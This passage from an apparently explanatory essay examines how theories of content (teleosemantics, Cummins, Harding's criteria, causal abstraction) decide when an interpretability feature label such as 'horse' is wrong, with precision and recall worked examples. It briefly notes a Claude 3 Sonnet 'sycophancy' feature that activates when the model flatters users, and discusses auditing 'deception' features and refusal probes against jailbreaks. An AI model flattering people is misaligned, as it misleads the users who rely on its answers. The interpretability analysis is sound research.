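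Training can select parts of a network even though the loss depends only on the final output. Natural selection also works through the survival and reproduction of whole animals, yet hearts have a function. Gradient descent is more fine-grained than natural selection, because it calculates a separate slope for every weight.

But a feature is different from a weight, because a direction in activation space depends on many weights and each weight can affect many directions. The training procedure also never compares two features and keeps the better one. Still, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Justin Garson counts the retention of some items over others as selection even when nothing reproduces. Garson had connections in the brain in mind, but a direction that survives training because it lowers the loss seems similar.

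A feature doesn't have a function merely because it survived training, however. Larry Wright originally proposed that a thing's function is an effect that explains why the thing is there. But if a man grips a live electric pole and the current prevents him from letting go, Wright's formula implies that the function of his grip is to let the current through. This is absurd, and Wright later added that the effect must be beneficial in some way. A feature could likewise persist as a by-product of other features that reduce the loss. To test for this, researchers could take copies of the network saved during training, remove the feature's direction from each, and see whether the loss on pictures of horses rises. If it never does, the feature probably has no function concerning horses, so activating on a cow can't be a failure to perform it.

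The sparse autoencoder has its own training history. If the horse feature got its function from that training, activating on a dark cow would be correct whenever doing so improved the reconstruction. To get a standard that concerns horses, a teleosemanticist has to identify the corresponding direction in the original network and examine how that network's training shaped that direction.

Later training can also change a function. Penguins' flippers descend from wings but no longer have the function of flight, so some philosophers hold that only recent selection determines function. Suppose a company fine-tunes the image model on night-time pictures from a farm, where the horse feature helps to detect livestock of any kind. On this view, the feature's function has changed, and its responses to dark cows are no longer errors. This view provides a reason for ignoring part of the training, which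 Dretske's learning period lacked, but it counts the end of training rather than the beginning.

### What next-token prediction rewards

An image model's training pictures at least come with captions such as "horse" or "cow", whereas a language model starts with pre-training, in which it only learns to predict the next token of existing text. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that this task looks purely "infra-linguistic", because success depends only on matching the text, whatever the world is like. If a story's narrator reports a horse in a dark lane and discovers on the next page that it was a cow, a model that predicts "cow" where the narrator wrote "horse" gets a higher loss than one that predicts "horse". By that standard, a horse feature that activates there is working correctly.

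Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that tracking the world can be an efficient way to predict text. The same situation can be described in many ways, so a model needs less capacity to represent the situation and derive the wording than to memorise sentences. Training on text could therefore favour states that carry information about the situation. Goldstein and Levinstein argue similarly that a model can predict the next word of a physics textbook more easily if it represents some physics.

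The best evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it a board or the rules. Li and colleagues trained a second program to read the state of each of the 64 squares from the model's activations, and it was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. Nanda and colleagues then found directions that represented "mine", "yours" and "empty". When they changed a square from "yours" to "mine" inside the model, its predictions changed to match the altered board. If the "mine" direction is active for an opponent's square, it misrepresents the board, and the model predicts legal moves less accurately.

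Othello is an unusually favourable case, because the rules determine exactly which moves can follow. Text about horses, by contrast, contains jokes, lies, metaphors and narrators who can't see in the dark. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that pre-training probably gives states a function concerning the world only in limited domains, and in a 2026 post about their paper they describe this argument as the more tentative one.

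They have more confidence in the later training, in which developers reward a chatbot for helpful, harmless and factually accurate answers. The accuracy of an answer about horses depends on what horses are like. So if a state persists through this training because it helps the model to answer accurately, it has a function that involves the world, even if the model still makes many mistakes, and it can fail at that function. Raters can reward false answers that they believe, but this should be rare for ordinary facts about horses. The argument has a more serious gap, because it covers only the states that the later training preserved for this reason. The horse feature may have formed during pre-training and passed through the later training unchanged, without contributing to any rewarded answer.

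Even a feature with a clear function might represent something English has no word for. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a network's states could be partly or wholly "alien", because its training history and conditions of success are so unlike ours. In that case, "horse" would be a false label for the feature even though the feature could misrepresent something.

### Swampman and identical weights

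If functions come from history, an object without a history has no functions. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being. This Swampman would talk and behave like the original, but on classical teleosemantics its internal states would represent nothing, because no process selected them. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a book on how AI systems could have content, calls this an arguably bad result.

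The corresponding case for a neural network is one whose weights were generated at random and happen to match the image model's. The horse feature activates on the same 60 cows in both networks, and every test gives the same result for both, but only the trained network misrepresents the cows as horses.

According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that Swampman would start without settled content, but thinks it would acquire it by interacting with its surroundings and learning from success and failure. A network with frozen weights never changes in response to feedback, so the random file would never acquire content this way. An early version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper proposes that a language model also learns, temporarily, from examples in its prompt, but an image classifier usually can't.

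Nobody will ever come across the random file, and ordinary copies of a trained network can inherit its history as offspring do. Still, the case raises a doubt about whether history is what researchers care about. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues that they care instead about how a model performs the tasks that people use it for now, and why it fails at them. It proposes that an AI system's function is what people design, deploy or use it for, and that a component's function is to do whatever contributes to that. Roman concrete is durable in seawater because minerals in it form plate-like structures. Forming these structures was the minerals' function, even though the Romans knew nothing of them. In the same way, the horse feature can have the function of carrying information about horses, even if no engineer knows it exists. Hurshman (2024) had argued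 that it can't, because engineers have no beliefs about what such components do.

Under these "deployment functions" the random network gets its standards as soon as someone uses it, but the standards change with the user. Activating on a dark cow is an error in a system that counts horses in a stable, but may be what the system needs if it warns drivers about large animals on the road. Perlman would add that this brings meaning in from outside, since a user's intentions already have content. The proposal therefore can't explain all meaning naturalistically, as teleosemantics aims to do. This matters less to an auditor, who only needs a standard independent of the label and can get one from the system's purpose.

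### Functions that fit more than one description

Fodor had another objection, separate from the Swampman case, which *Making AI Intelligible* illustrates with flies. If all and only flies are small, dark, flying things, then catching flies and catching small, dark, flying things are equally good for a frog, and selection can't favour one over the other. The frog's history therefore doesn't settle whether the state represents flies or small, dark, flying things.

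For the horse feature, some of this depends on what was in the training data:

- If the data included dark cows with the caption "cow", activating on them tended to raise the loss. Those activations can't explain why training kept the feature, so they are errors.
- If careless annotators captioned the dark cows "horse", activating on them lowered the loss, and detecting them is part of the feature's function.
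- If there were no dark cows, "horse" and "horse or cow at night" fit the history equally well.

Even if the training data contained no cows at night, a defender of teleosemantics can still prefer "horse" to "horse or cow at night", because horses explain why training kept the feature and the addition explains nothing further. This is a good answer to the disjunction problem, but it doesn't rule out "horse-shaped outline", which also explains why training kept the feature, perhaps more directly than "horse" does. Teleosemantics is therefore better at excluding stray cases than at choosing between two sensible descriptions of the normal ones.

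Coelho Mollo and Millière consider such worries misguided if one treats a theory of content as a scientific theory, meant to explain behaviour. Perhaps a theory can explain behaviour without settling every case. But a labeller has to choose some words, and a response to a rocking horse would be a mistake if the feature means "horse" but correct if it means "horse-shaped outline". Testing the feature on rocking horses would show whether it responds to them, but not whether the response was a mistake.

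### Cummins on content and target

In *More about Error* and the chapter after it, Cummins (1996) argues that these theories share a flaw. Using a representation means applying it to something, which Cummins calls its target. Causal theories and teleosemantics both propose conditions under which the application is correct, then identify the representation's content with its target under those conditions. Like Perlman, Cummins therefore counts them as use theories, and concludes that content must not depend on use at all.

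The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the distinction with a person who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a cat. The content is *cat*, the target is the paper, and the error is the mismatch between them. Similarly, if the horse feature's content is *horse* and its target is the animal in the photograph, the feature misrepresents the dark cow, and would do so even if the same error occurred every night.

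On this account, a representation can be effective without being accurate. A field mouse that mistakes a crow for a hawk wastes some energy, but one that mistakes a hawk for a crow may die. A fast detector that raises many false alarms can therefore be better for the mouse than a slow, accurate one. Suppose the image model's training penalised a missed horse ten times as heavily as a false alarm. Activating on any doubtful shape in the dark would then lower the loss, and those activations would count as correct under a theory that equated correctness with effectiveness. Teleosemantics can avoid this result if the feature's function is to detect horses, just as the function of the prey animal's detector is to detect predators. But the theorist then has to show that the feature's function is to detect horses rather than to activate whenever a false alarm is worth the risk.

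Cummins also distinguishes avoidable errors from unavoidable ones. Someone who doesn't know that shrews exist may be bound to mistake one for a mouse, but a zoologist could avoid that mistake. For the cow in the dark, researchers can look for a cow feature in the same network. If one activates on cows in daylight, the network had a better representation available and failed to use it. If there is none, "horse" may have been the closest it could get, even in good light.

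All this assumes that something other than use gives the feature the content *horse*. Cummins himself proposes that a representation's structure does this, roughly as the layout of a map matches the layout of a town. Goldstein and Levinstein point out the usual difficulty that several different sets of things can share one structure. A single direction also has hardly any structure to match. One could consider the horse feature together with its neighbours. Researchers have done this with colour words, whose arrangement inside language models partly matches how similar people judge the colours to be. But a pattern of similarities that fits horses, donkeys and cows might also fit their outlines, or the words for them.

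Targets depend on functions too. Cummins's example is a mechanism whose business is to represent the current position on a chessboard, and "business" sounds much like "function". A defender of Cummins can reply that this function is easier to establish than the function of representing horses. An image classifier has to identify the animal in the picture, so the animal is the target. But the target of a feature in the middle of a language model is less clear, especially when the text mentions a horse, a cow and a saddle in one sentence.

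The theories require quite different evidence, and diagnosing a particular misfire may take several kinds (see "Telling a wrong label from a misfiring feature").

| Theory | What makes a feature wrong | What a researcher would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Two-factor theory | It activates on something outside its reference, although its role allows this | The feature's triggers and effects, plus whatever a separate theory says fixes reference |
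| Asymmetric dependence | It activates on something that has this effect only because another cause does | Whether cows still activate it after retraining removes its response to horses, and the reverse |
| Teleosemantics, Millikan's version | The condition that made its use successful in the past is absent | Which later layers use it, and what was in the training inputs when that use lowered the loss |
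| Teleosemantics, Neander's version | It activates without the pattern that selection favoured it for responding to | Which visible or textual pattern it responded to during training, and whether that response lowered the loss |
| Teleosemantics, Shea's version | The correlation that explains the system's success fails in this case | Which correlation later layers exploit, and whether feedback stabilised that use |
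| Deployment functions | It fails to make its usual contribution to what people use the system for | The system's intended task, and how the feature contributes to it |
| Cummins's account | Its content doesn't match its target | The structure it shares with what it represents, and what it is applied to in this case |

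## Error judged by a network's own causal structure

Most of the theories in the table depend on facts outside the trained network, such as what gradient descent rewarded or what people use the system for. Interpretability researchers often lack these facts, but they have unusually good access to the network itself. They can record every activation, overwrite any of them and run the network again to see what changes. Some philosophers have therefore tried to base a test of representation and misrepresentation on such experiments.

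### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it meets three criteria:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the network uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

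Harding intends these criteria to suit both teleosemantics and conceptual-role theories, and doesn't present them as a new theory. The third criterion exists because researchers want to explain a network's failures as well as its successes. In Harding's made-up example, the language model BERT, given extra training in judging grammar, wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suspects that the model mistook "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation can be right only if the model's activations can represent a noun as a verb.

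To test for information, the researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts the part of speech from the activation vector $h$. If the probe $g$ does well on examples outside its training set, the activations carry the information. But a probe can also pick up information that the network never uses, so the test for use involves changing the activations. The researcher applies a change $a$ that makes the probe less certain, which means that the entropy $H$ of its prediction rises:

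$$H\big(g(a(h))\big) > H\big(g(h)\big)$$

If a network uses information about a property, removing that information should make its output worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99 per cent and "are" at 1 per cent, which is an entropy of 0.08 bits. Without information about whether the subject is singular, it should split about evenly between the two, which is an entropy of 1 bit. If it switches to "was" instead, the researcher has probably disturbed something else.

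The test for misrepresentation moves the activations towards the truth. Let $p$ be the correct answer, which for "waltzes" is a noun with probability 1. The change has to bring the probe's prediction closer to $p$, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p \,\|\, g(a(h))\big) < D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p \,\|\, g(h)\big)$$

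If the probe assigns "noun" a probability of 10 per cent before the change and 80 per cent after it, the divergence falls from 3.3 bits to 0.3. If BERT is then more likely to accept the sentence, Harding concludes that the activations had misrepresented "waltzes". In both tests, the change must leave the readings of probes for other properties roughly the same, or the output might have changed for an unrelated reason.

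Strictly, these conditions must hold for every probe that could plausibly stand in for how later layers read the activations, and for every other property. No experiment can check that, and Harding treats the tests as an ideal that real experiments approximate. When two properties are so closely correlated that nobody can change one without changing the other, Harding allows that it may be indeterminate which one the activations represent.

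### A circuit that can be wrong

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, apply the same criteria to whole algorithms. Their main tool is causal abstraction, a relation between a detailed causal model, such as a neural network, and a simpler one, such as an algorithm with a few variables. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the network and $\mathcal{H}$ the algorithm. A map $\tau$ translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and a map $\omega$ translates each intervention $i$ on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm abstracts the network if

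$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

for every intervention that $\omega$ covers. In words, altering the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as making the corresponding alteration to the algorithm and running that. This is more demanding than matching inputs to outputs, because two programs can give the same answers by different steps.

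Their example comes from a task that psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees. The subject sees two shapes and two faces and has to judge whether the shapes and the facial expressions have the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or both differ. A simple circuit can do this. Inputs $A_1$ and $A_2$ stand for the shapes, and $A_3$ and $A_4$ for the expressions. $B_1$ is 1 if $A_1$ and $A_2$ match and 0 if they don't. $B_2$ does the same for $A_3$ and $A_4$, and $C$ is 1 if $B_1$ and $B_2$ match.

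Suppose both shapes are squares and both faces are smiling, so that all four inputs are 1:

| What the experimenter does | $B_1$ | $B_2$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Forces $B_2$ to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Forces $B_1$ and $B_2$ to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Forcing $B_2$ to 0 makes the circuit give the wrong answer. $B_2$ then has the value it normally has when the faces differ, and $C$ responds as it would if they differed. Geiger and colleagues therefore say that $B_2$ misrepresents the faces.

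The last row shows that two errors can cancel out, which leaves a gap in Harding's test. If an experimenter corrects only $B_2$ in that row, $C$ goes from 1 to 0 and the output gets worse, even though $B_2$ was wrong. A correction that fails to improve the output therefore doesn't show that the original representation was accurate.

A neural network can inherit these contents from the circuit. In a small hand-built network, two hidden units together serve as $B_2$. One holds $A_3 - A_4$ and the other $A_4 - A_3$, with negative results set to zero, so the two units are equal only when the faces match. To force $B_2$ to 0, the experimenter gives them the values 1 and 0, which they would have for a smile followed by a frown. Replacing activations with those from another input is called an interchange intervention. Trained networks seldom match the circuit this neatly. In one that had learned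 this task, Geiger and others found no group of neurons that matched $B_2$, but found a match after rotating the space of activations, which means looking at directions instead of single neurons.

The example takes for granted what the inputs and output represent, so, like deployment functions, it can't explain all content from scratch. Someone judging a label can usually accept this assumption. Nobody disputes that the image model's input is a photograph or that its output is an animal's name.

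A more important limitation is that the experimenter caused the error, like someone bending a thermometer's needle. This shows that an error is possible, which is all the third criterion requires, but a network that matched the circuit exactly would never make the mistake without intervention. A network can make mistakes on its own, as the horse feature seems to do with dark cows, only if it matches the simple circuit imperfectly.

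### Choosing between a simple and an exact description

Geiger and colleagues consider a network of this kind. Suppose, for example, that there are ten facial expressions and therefore 100 ordered pairs. For 99 pairs, the network does what the simple circuit does. For a smile followed by a smirk, the units that correspond to $B_2$ take the values they normally have for matching faces, and the network gives the wrong answer. It seems natural to say that the network has misrepresented the two faces as the same.

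But a more complicated circuit fits all 100 pairs. Its variable $B_2^*$ is 1 for "the same expression, or a smile followed by a smirk". On this description, 1 was the correct value and no intermediate state was wrong. This is the disjunction problem again, and causal abstraction seems to make it worse, because strictly speaking the network implements the complicated circuit and not the simple one. Geiger and colleagues conclude that intermediate states can misrepresent only if there is some reason to prefer a less accurate description.

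Harding's test doesn't provide the reason. Setting the units to their value for different faces improves the output, so by that test the network misrepresented *sameness*. But the researcher chose sameness as the property to test. A defender of the complicated circuit can reply that the units correctly represented the disjunction, and that the error was in the later layers, which relied on a disjunction when the task was about sameness. Both sides agree that the network failed at its task, but they disagree about whether the intermediate state was in error, which a person judging its label needs to know.

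Geiger and colleagues mention three possible reasons to prefer the simple circuit, without committing to any: it is simpler, it may predict new cases better, and the system may tend to correct the exception.

Simplicity is a reason to prefer the simple circuit only if we are willing to leave out the exception, a smile followed by a smirk. "The same expression" is shorter than "the same expression, or a smile followed by a smirk", but a full account of the network's behaviour has to record the exception somewhere, and recording it as an error takes about as many words as writing it into the content.

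When exceptions follow a pattern, the disjunction can even be the simpler description. Listing which 60 of the horse feature's 1,000 photographs were exceptions takes about 323 bits. The phrase "or cow in the dark" has 18 characters, which a computer ordinarily stores in 144 bits, and it identifies the same photographs if every dark cow activates the feature. So a preference for simplicity may let a few scattered misfires count as errors, but a systematic error is easy to describe and will tend to become part of the content.

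Geiger and colleagues judge a description mainly by how well it predicts behavior in new cases. If a child who has mastered shapes and faces really uses the simple circuit, the child should also succeed with shapes and arrows. They cite evidence of something similar in language models, where finding the variables a model uses to decide whether a price lies between two numbers helps predict how well it will do when the price is in Turkish lira.

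For the smile and the smirk, the result depends on whether the exception recurs. If the network mishandled one pair of photographs but gets the next smile and smirk right, the simple circuit predicts better and the exception looks like an accident. If it gets every such pair wrong, the complicated circuit predicts better. If it also confuses a grin with a smile, a third circuit, whose variable means "similar expressions", predicts better than either. Dark cows activate the horse feature reliably, so "horse or cow in the dark" predicts better than "horse". Similarly, when a child fails with arrows, Geiger and colleagues conclude that $B_2$ represents sameness only within some limited domain, not that it misrepresents arrows.

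**Self-correction.** Following Cameron Buckner, Geiger and colleagues suggest that the larger system might treat its wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it. The simple circuit would then be an ideal that the network moves towards. Unlike the other two reasons, this one can apply to an error that is systematic and easy to predict. It also rests on a physical difference between the two descriptions, because the system moves from the complicated circuit towards the simple one and not the other way.

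An image model with fixed weights has no such tendency once training is over. Researchers could look for one by resuming the training and checking whether the feature stops activating on dark cows, though the result would depend on how accurate the captions were. A language model that writes out its reasoning can also correct itself without any change in its weights. It may write "horse", come to a mention of horns and change its answer to "cow". Perlman would again count the correction as one more use. Still, if a system reliably reverses a response when it gets more information, that is a better reason to call the response an error than brevity alone.

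### The theorem that makes implementation trivial

Whether a network matches an algorithm also depends on the translation between them. Geiger and colleagues describe another circuit that compares the two shapes and computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, but never compares the faces separately. An experimenter can still recover $B_2$ from it, because the faces match exactly when the shape result equals the final answer. Forcing this recovered $B_2$ to 0 requires rewiring the circuit so that the final answer is always the opposite of the shape result. If such translations count, the circuit implements the simple algorithm, although few people would say that any part of it represents whether the faces match.

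Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, without limits on the translation, nearly any network that solves a task implements any algorithm that solves it. Their theorem assumes that the possible inputs form a countable set, as texts and digital images do. It also assumes that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer has states leading to each possible output, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

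The proof builds the translation layer by layer. Since no layer loses information, each input produces a distinct activation vector, and the translation can act as a lookup table that maps each vector to the algorithm's value for that input. Interventions are harder because they mix parts of the states that different inputs produce. The translation assigns each new mixture an unused activation vector that leads to the output the algorithm would give. There are uncountably many such vectors and only countably many mixtures, so an unused one is always available.

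A translation that exists in theory might be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues also trained some. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to supply "Juana". The algorithm uses a single intermediate variable for the order in which the names appear. With a flexible, non-linear translation, the algorithm perfectly matched models with random weights, even though these models couldn't do the task at all. But a translation trained on one set of names did badly on sentences with other names. In a task like the one with shapes and faces, the translation for an algorithm that begins by copying the first item never got much beyond 50 per cent.

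The theorem undermines attempts to locate errors by causal structure alone. Suppose the task is defined by the actual answers of the network that fails on a smile and a smirk, including the wrong one. Given the theorem's other assumptions, the network then implements the complicated circuit, in which $B_2^*$ is correct. But it also implements a circuit in which $B_2$ compares the faces correctly and a later step does not use the result for that one pair. With unrestricted translations, there is no fact about which step contains the exception, and claims about the content of intermediate states are too easy to satisfy to be informative.

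Geiger and colleagues accept that the network implements all these algorithms but deny that all of them explain what it does. They would use generalisation to identify the ones that do, and the failure with new names suggests that this can work. The alternative is to allow only linear translations, which read a variable from one or more directions. In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear translations came close to a perfect match only after the model had learned the task with the names. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't justify the restriction to linear translations, which sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

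A restriction of this kind also makes error possible. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares concepts of representation across several fields, points out that even the best linear decoder makes mistakes, and that these may count as misrepresentations. This is reasonable if the network's later layers also read the activations linearly; otherwise the mistakes are the decoder's, not the network's. Small recurrent networks sometimes store sequences in a non-linear form, but Geiger and colleagues know of no variable that a pretrained large language model stores this way.

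The theorem is less of a problem for labels on sparse autoencoder features than for claims about whole algorithms. The autoencoder fixes a feature's direction before anyone describes it, so the labeller can choose only the words and can't pick a convenient translation. A researcher who starts with the word "deception" and trains a powerful probe to find it has much more freedom, and should at least check the probe on kinds of text it wasn't trained on.

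### Whether representation requires possible error

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) leaves the possibility of misrepresentation out of its criteria for representation, though others include it. On Yetman's account, an internal state represents a thing if the state carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman offers these conditions as jointly sufficient but doesn't commit to their being necessary.

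Yetman argues against Harding's criterion using the example of a map of Toronto. Someone who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while someone whose map is right only about the highways will do fine if they keep to the highways. The accuracy of a representation therefore doesn't explain success or failure by itself, because both also depend on how the system uses the representation. Yetman adds that knowledge is a kind of representation and can't be false.

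The map examples show that a network's wrong answer is weak evidence that a particular feature misrepresented something. Later layers may be misusing an accurate feature, as the defender of the complicated circuit claimed. But the examples don't show that representations can be immune to error. The map with the wrong side streets is wrong even if its owner never leaves the highway, and Yetman's example depends on our seeing that. The point about knowledge is weaker still, because although knowledge has to be true, the mental state that amounts to knowledge could have been false if the world had been different.

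So the dispute is more about how to identify representations than about whether they can be wrong. Yetman's conditions let a researcher establish that a feature represents something about animals before deciding whether its response to the cow is an error. They don't help with that decision, because the feature carries information about both horses and the disjunction "horse or cow at night", and the network can use either.

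Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, also set no separate criterion for misrepresentation. They propose four standards for deciding whether an internal state of a language model is enough like a belief to be called one: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. Requiring that the state also be able to misrepresent would be redundant, because researchers measure accuracy by comparing what they decode from the model with facts they already know, and a state that can score well can also be wrong about a particular sentence. Herrmann and Levinstein add that if a model represents truth poorly and the mistakes make no difference to its performance, it isn't worthwhile to call the representations beliefs.

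Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy standard limits how many exceptions a researcher can explain away as errors. In earlier work, they re-examined probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true. On a set of common facts, the probes were right more than 80 per cent of the time. When the researchers added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. They concluded that the probes had found something that happened to coincide with truth in the original sentences, rather than that the model represented truth and misrepresented most negations. Similarly, if the horse feature responded to as many cows as horses, we would have good reason to doubt the label and little reason to call the responses to cows errors.

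## Stating a label so that it can fail

A feature label such as "horse" is neither true nor false, and can't be tested, until someone states the claim about the feature that it stands for. Researchers often don't. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, presents its labels as "brief interpretability anchors" rather than definitive names. Researchers are free to use labels that way, but a label that stands for no claim can't serve as evidence in an audit.

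In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) complained that the field relied too much on intuition and urged researchers to turn their intuitions into hypotheses that could fail. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) goes further by making testable predictions part of the definition of a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability.

### Input, output and role

Someone who calls a feature "horse" could mean at least three things:

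- **Input:** the feature activates on text about horses.
- **Output:** raising the feature's activation makes the model write about horses.
- **Role:** the model uses the feature to reason about horses, for example to work out that the animal's young is a foal.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates mainly on text about business and finance. Raising its activation makes the model write about war, seemingly because the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The label "business" is therefore true of the feature's inputs but false of its outputs.

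Some features have no simple input label. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes one in Google's Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. It activates wherever the model is likely to produce such a word next, so a full description of its inputs would have to cover every context that makes one likely.

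Evidence for one claim is therefore weak evidence for another. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, if activations at some layer predict when a model will refuse a request, researchers can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they can say that the intervention works under the conditions they tried. They still can't say that they have found the refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work against new jailbreaks.

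### Concepts and propositions

Philosophers distinguish a concept, such as *horse*, from a proposition, such as *there is a horse in the lane*. Only the proposition can be true or false. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that knowing which concepts are active in a system isn't enough to tell what it represents. If *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition isn't enough either, because a system might represent the outbreak of a war as a fact or as a goal.

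Chalmers thinks that sparse autoencoders are better at finding concepts than propositions, although a few features may be exceptions. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, seems to encode that a piece of code is unsafe, which is closer to a proposition. Another is labeled "sycophancy" and activates when the model is sycophantic. But a model can flatter people without having a concept of flattery, so this feature may reflect the model's behavior rather than anything it represents.

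An auditor who finds a "deception" feature active therefore can't conclude that the model intends to deceive anyone. The model may be summarising a detective novel or explaining why it won't lie. The same distinction affects what counts as an error in the horse feature. If the feature stands only for the concept, activating on "there were no horses in the lane" is correct. Activating on a cow in the dark is a mistake only if activation means something like *this is a horse*. The input claim is easier to test because it requires only that the text be about horses, whatever it says about them.

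### Precision and recall

As before, let $A$ be the set of passages that activate the feature and $L$ the set that fit the label. Two fractions measure how well they match:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap L|}{|A|} \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap L|}{|L|}$$

Precision is the share of the feature's activations that the label fits. Recall is the share of passages fitting the label that activate the feature. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) read a label as the claim that a neuron activates on all and only the texts that fit it. That claim is true only if precision and recall are both 1. Both measures test only the input claim, not the other two.

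Papers differ in which way round they use the two names, so readers should check. Huang and colleagues swap them, as do Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. Both groups treat the label as a prediction of when the feature will activate, whereas the definitions above treat the feature as a detector of whatever the label names.

Low precision means the label is too narrow or wrong, and low recall means it is too broad. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" has perfect precision but poor recall, because most uses of the word leave the feature inactive. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" has perfect recall but lower precision, because it misses every activation after "won't".

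Neither fraction is enough by itself. Oikarinen and colleagues checked 18 measures by taking a correct label and either removing half of the cases it covered or adding as many wrong cases as there were right ones. A sensible measure should fall both times. Precision failed to notice the additions and recall failed to notice the removals. One of the measures that passed both checks was the F1 score, which combines the two fractions and comes out the same whichever way round one names them:

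$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,|A \cap L|}{|A| + |L|}$$

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Of 100,000 passages, 1,200 concern horses. The feature activates on 1,000 passages, of which 900 concern horses and 100 concern cows at dusk. The label "horse" therefore has a precision of 900/1,000, or 0.90, and a recall of 900/1,200, or 0.75.

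A labeller could remove the 100 exceptions by widening the label to "horse or cow at dusk". Suppose 400 of the passages concern cows at dusk. The new label fits all 1,000 activations, but it fits 1,600 passages in total, so its recall drops to 0.625. The labeller could instead list the exceptions, making the label "horse, or one of these 100 listed passages". That label covers only 1,300 passages and has a recall of 0.77.

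The last two columns of the table give the results for a second set of 100,000 passages, with the same proportions as the first but none of the same passages.

| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 | Precision on new passages | Recall on new passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Horse or cow at dusk | 1.00 | 0.625 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.625 |
| Horse, or one of these 100 listed passages | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

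Widening a label doesn't automatically make it true. Adding "or cow at dusk" accounts for 100 activations, but it also wrongly implies that the feature should activate on 300 other passages about cows at dusk. An extra clause raises the F1 score only if the fraction of added cases on which the feature activates is more than half the current score. For "horse", that threshold is 41 per cent. The feature activates on only 25 per cent of the passages about cows at dusk, so the score falls.

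Labels can still be wrong despite the disjunction problem, because a labeller has to express the wider content in words, and words such as "cow at dusk" cover cases the labeller hasn't seen. The only label that cannot fail is "whatever activates this feature", which scores 1.00 on both measures with any data but is uninformative.

"Horse" is also an incomplete label, since the feature activates on a quarter of the dusk cows as well as on horses, and on nothing else. Perhaps the 100 passages are the ones that describe only the cow's outline. If so, "horse, or the outline of a cow at dusk" would score as well as the list on the first set of passages and keep that score on the second. A labeller would learn something about the feature by finding such a description, but not by writing the list.

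### How to penalise patching

The list has the best F1 score of the three labels on the original passages, so anyone choosing by that score alone would pick the label that can't predict new exceptions. It scores the same as "horse" on new passages, because none of the listed passages appear again. This is why Oikarinen and colleagues insist that the data used to test a label must not overlap with the data used to write it.

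If a labeller revises a label after testing it, the final label needs a test on passages that played no part in any earlier round, because the passages that prompted a revision have become part of the data behind the new label. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that revises labels in this way. It keeps several candidate labels for a feature, tests each on 12 passages that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, and revises the candidates in light of the failures, typically for up to five rounds.

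A length limit also helps. Dugan and colleagues allowed 20 words, which is too few to list 100 passages but enough for "horse or cow at dusk" and several more unrelated clauses. Paulo and colleagues note that current scoring methods ignore length, though they think shorter labels are generally more useful.

*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instead has a language model grade labels using a rubric that penalizes lists of unrelated things and accepts comma-separated terms only if they describe a single property. That would stop most patching. However, a polysemantic feature responds to unrelated things, so a list is the correct description of it. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery* handles this by reporting the feature itself as polysemantic if quite different labels do about equally well.

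### The simulation score

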